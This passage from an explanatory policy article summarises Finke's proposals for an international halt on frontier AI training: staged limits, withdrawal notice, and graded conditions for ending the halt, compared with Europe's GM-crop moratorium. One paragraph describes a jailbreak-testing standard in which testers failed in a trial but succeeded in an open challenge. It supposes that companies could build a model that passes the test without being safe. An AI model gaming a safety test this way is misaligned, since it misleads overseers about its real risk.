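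Finke suggests the simpler precaution of raising the computing limit in steps rather than removing it all at once. He would also require four months' notice from any country that wanted to withdraw because of extraordinary events, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The notice would give other countries time to respond to an open withdrawal, but it would not help against a government that prepared first and gave notice later, or one that, like Khrushchev's, gave two days' warning.

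### Conditions for ending a halt

Finke compared the exit clauses of major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none of them defines when the treaty's purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. He grades possible conditions for ending an AI halt by several standards, including accuracy (how well the condition reflects the real danger) and verifiability (how easily everyone can tell that it has been met). The GM halt can serve as a rough test of the same conditions.

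| Condition for ending the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | What happened in the GM case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Ministers set none |
| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Several governments wanted proof of "no adverse effect", which nobody could give |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Scientific advisers favoured nearly all the products, but ministers still refused |
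| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded | Governments added new demands after 1999 |

A halt that could end only when there were no AI incidents would probably never end. Finke cites a database with 370 AI incidents for 2025, more than half of them caused by malicious people. They would still have today's models during a halt, and anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause an incident on purpose.

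Progress in safety is closer to what supporters of a halt care about, but someone has to decide how much progress is enough. Scher and colleagues would wait until developers could build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades. Finke describes a more concrete standard, which a model meets if well-paid testers all fail to make it produce harmful output. In one experiment, no tester in the main trial broke the system on all ten test cases, but in an open challenge several people did so within five days. Such a standard would give a clear result, but companies would have a strong incentive to build a model that passed the test without being safe in other ways.

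Leaving the decision to experts would not solve the problem either. European ministers ignored favourable advice on GM plants partly because their voters objected to more than the risks scientists had assessed. Proof that a model obeyed its instructions would not satisfy people who want an AI halt because they fear for their jobs.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the governments could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. This could lead to the same quarrel as in Europe, where governments kept adding conditions. But GM approvals stayed blocked when governments disagreed, so opponents gained from every new demand. Under Finke's plan, an extension would need agreement, so a government that wanted to resume training could wait out the five years and refuse to extend.
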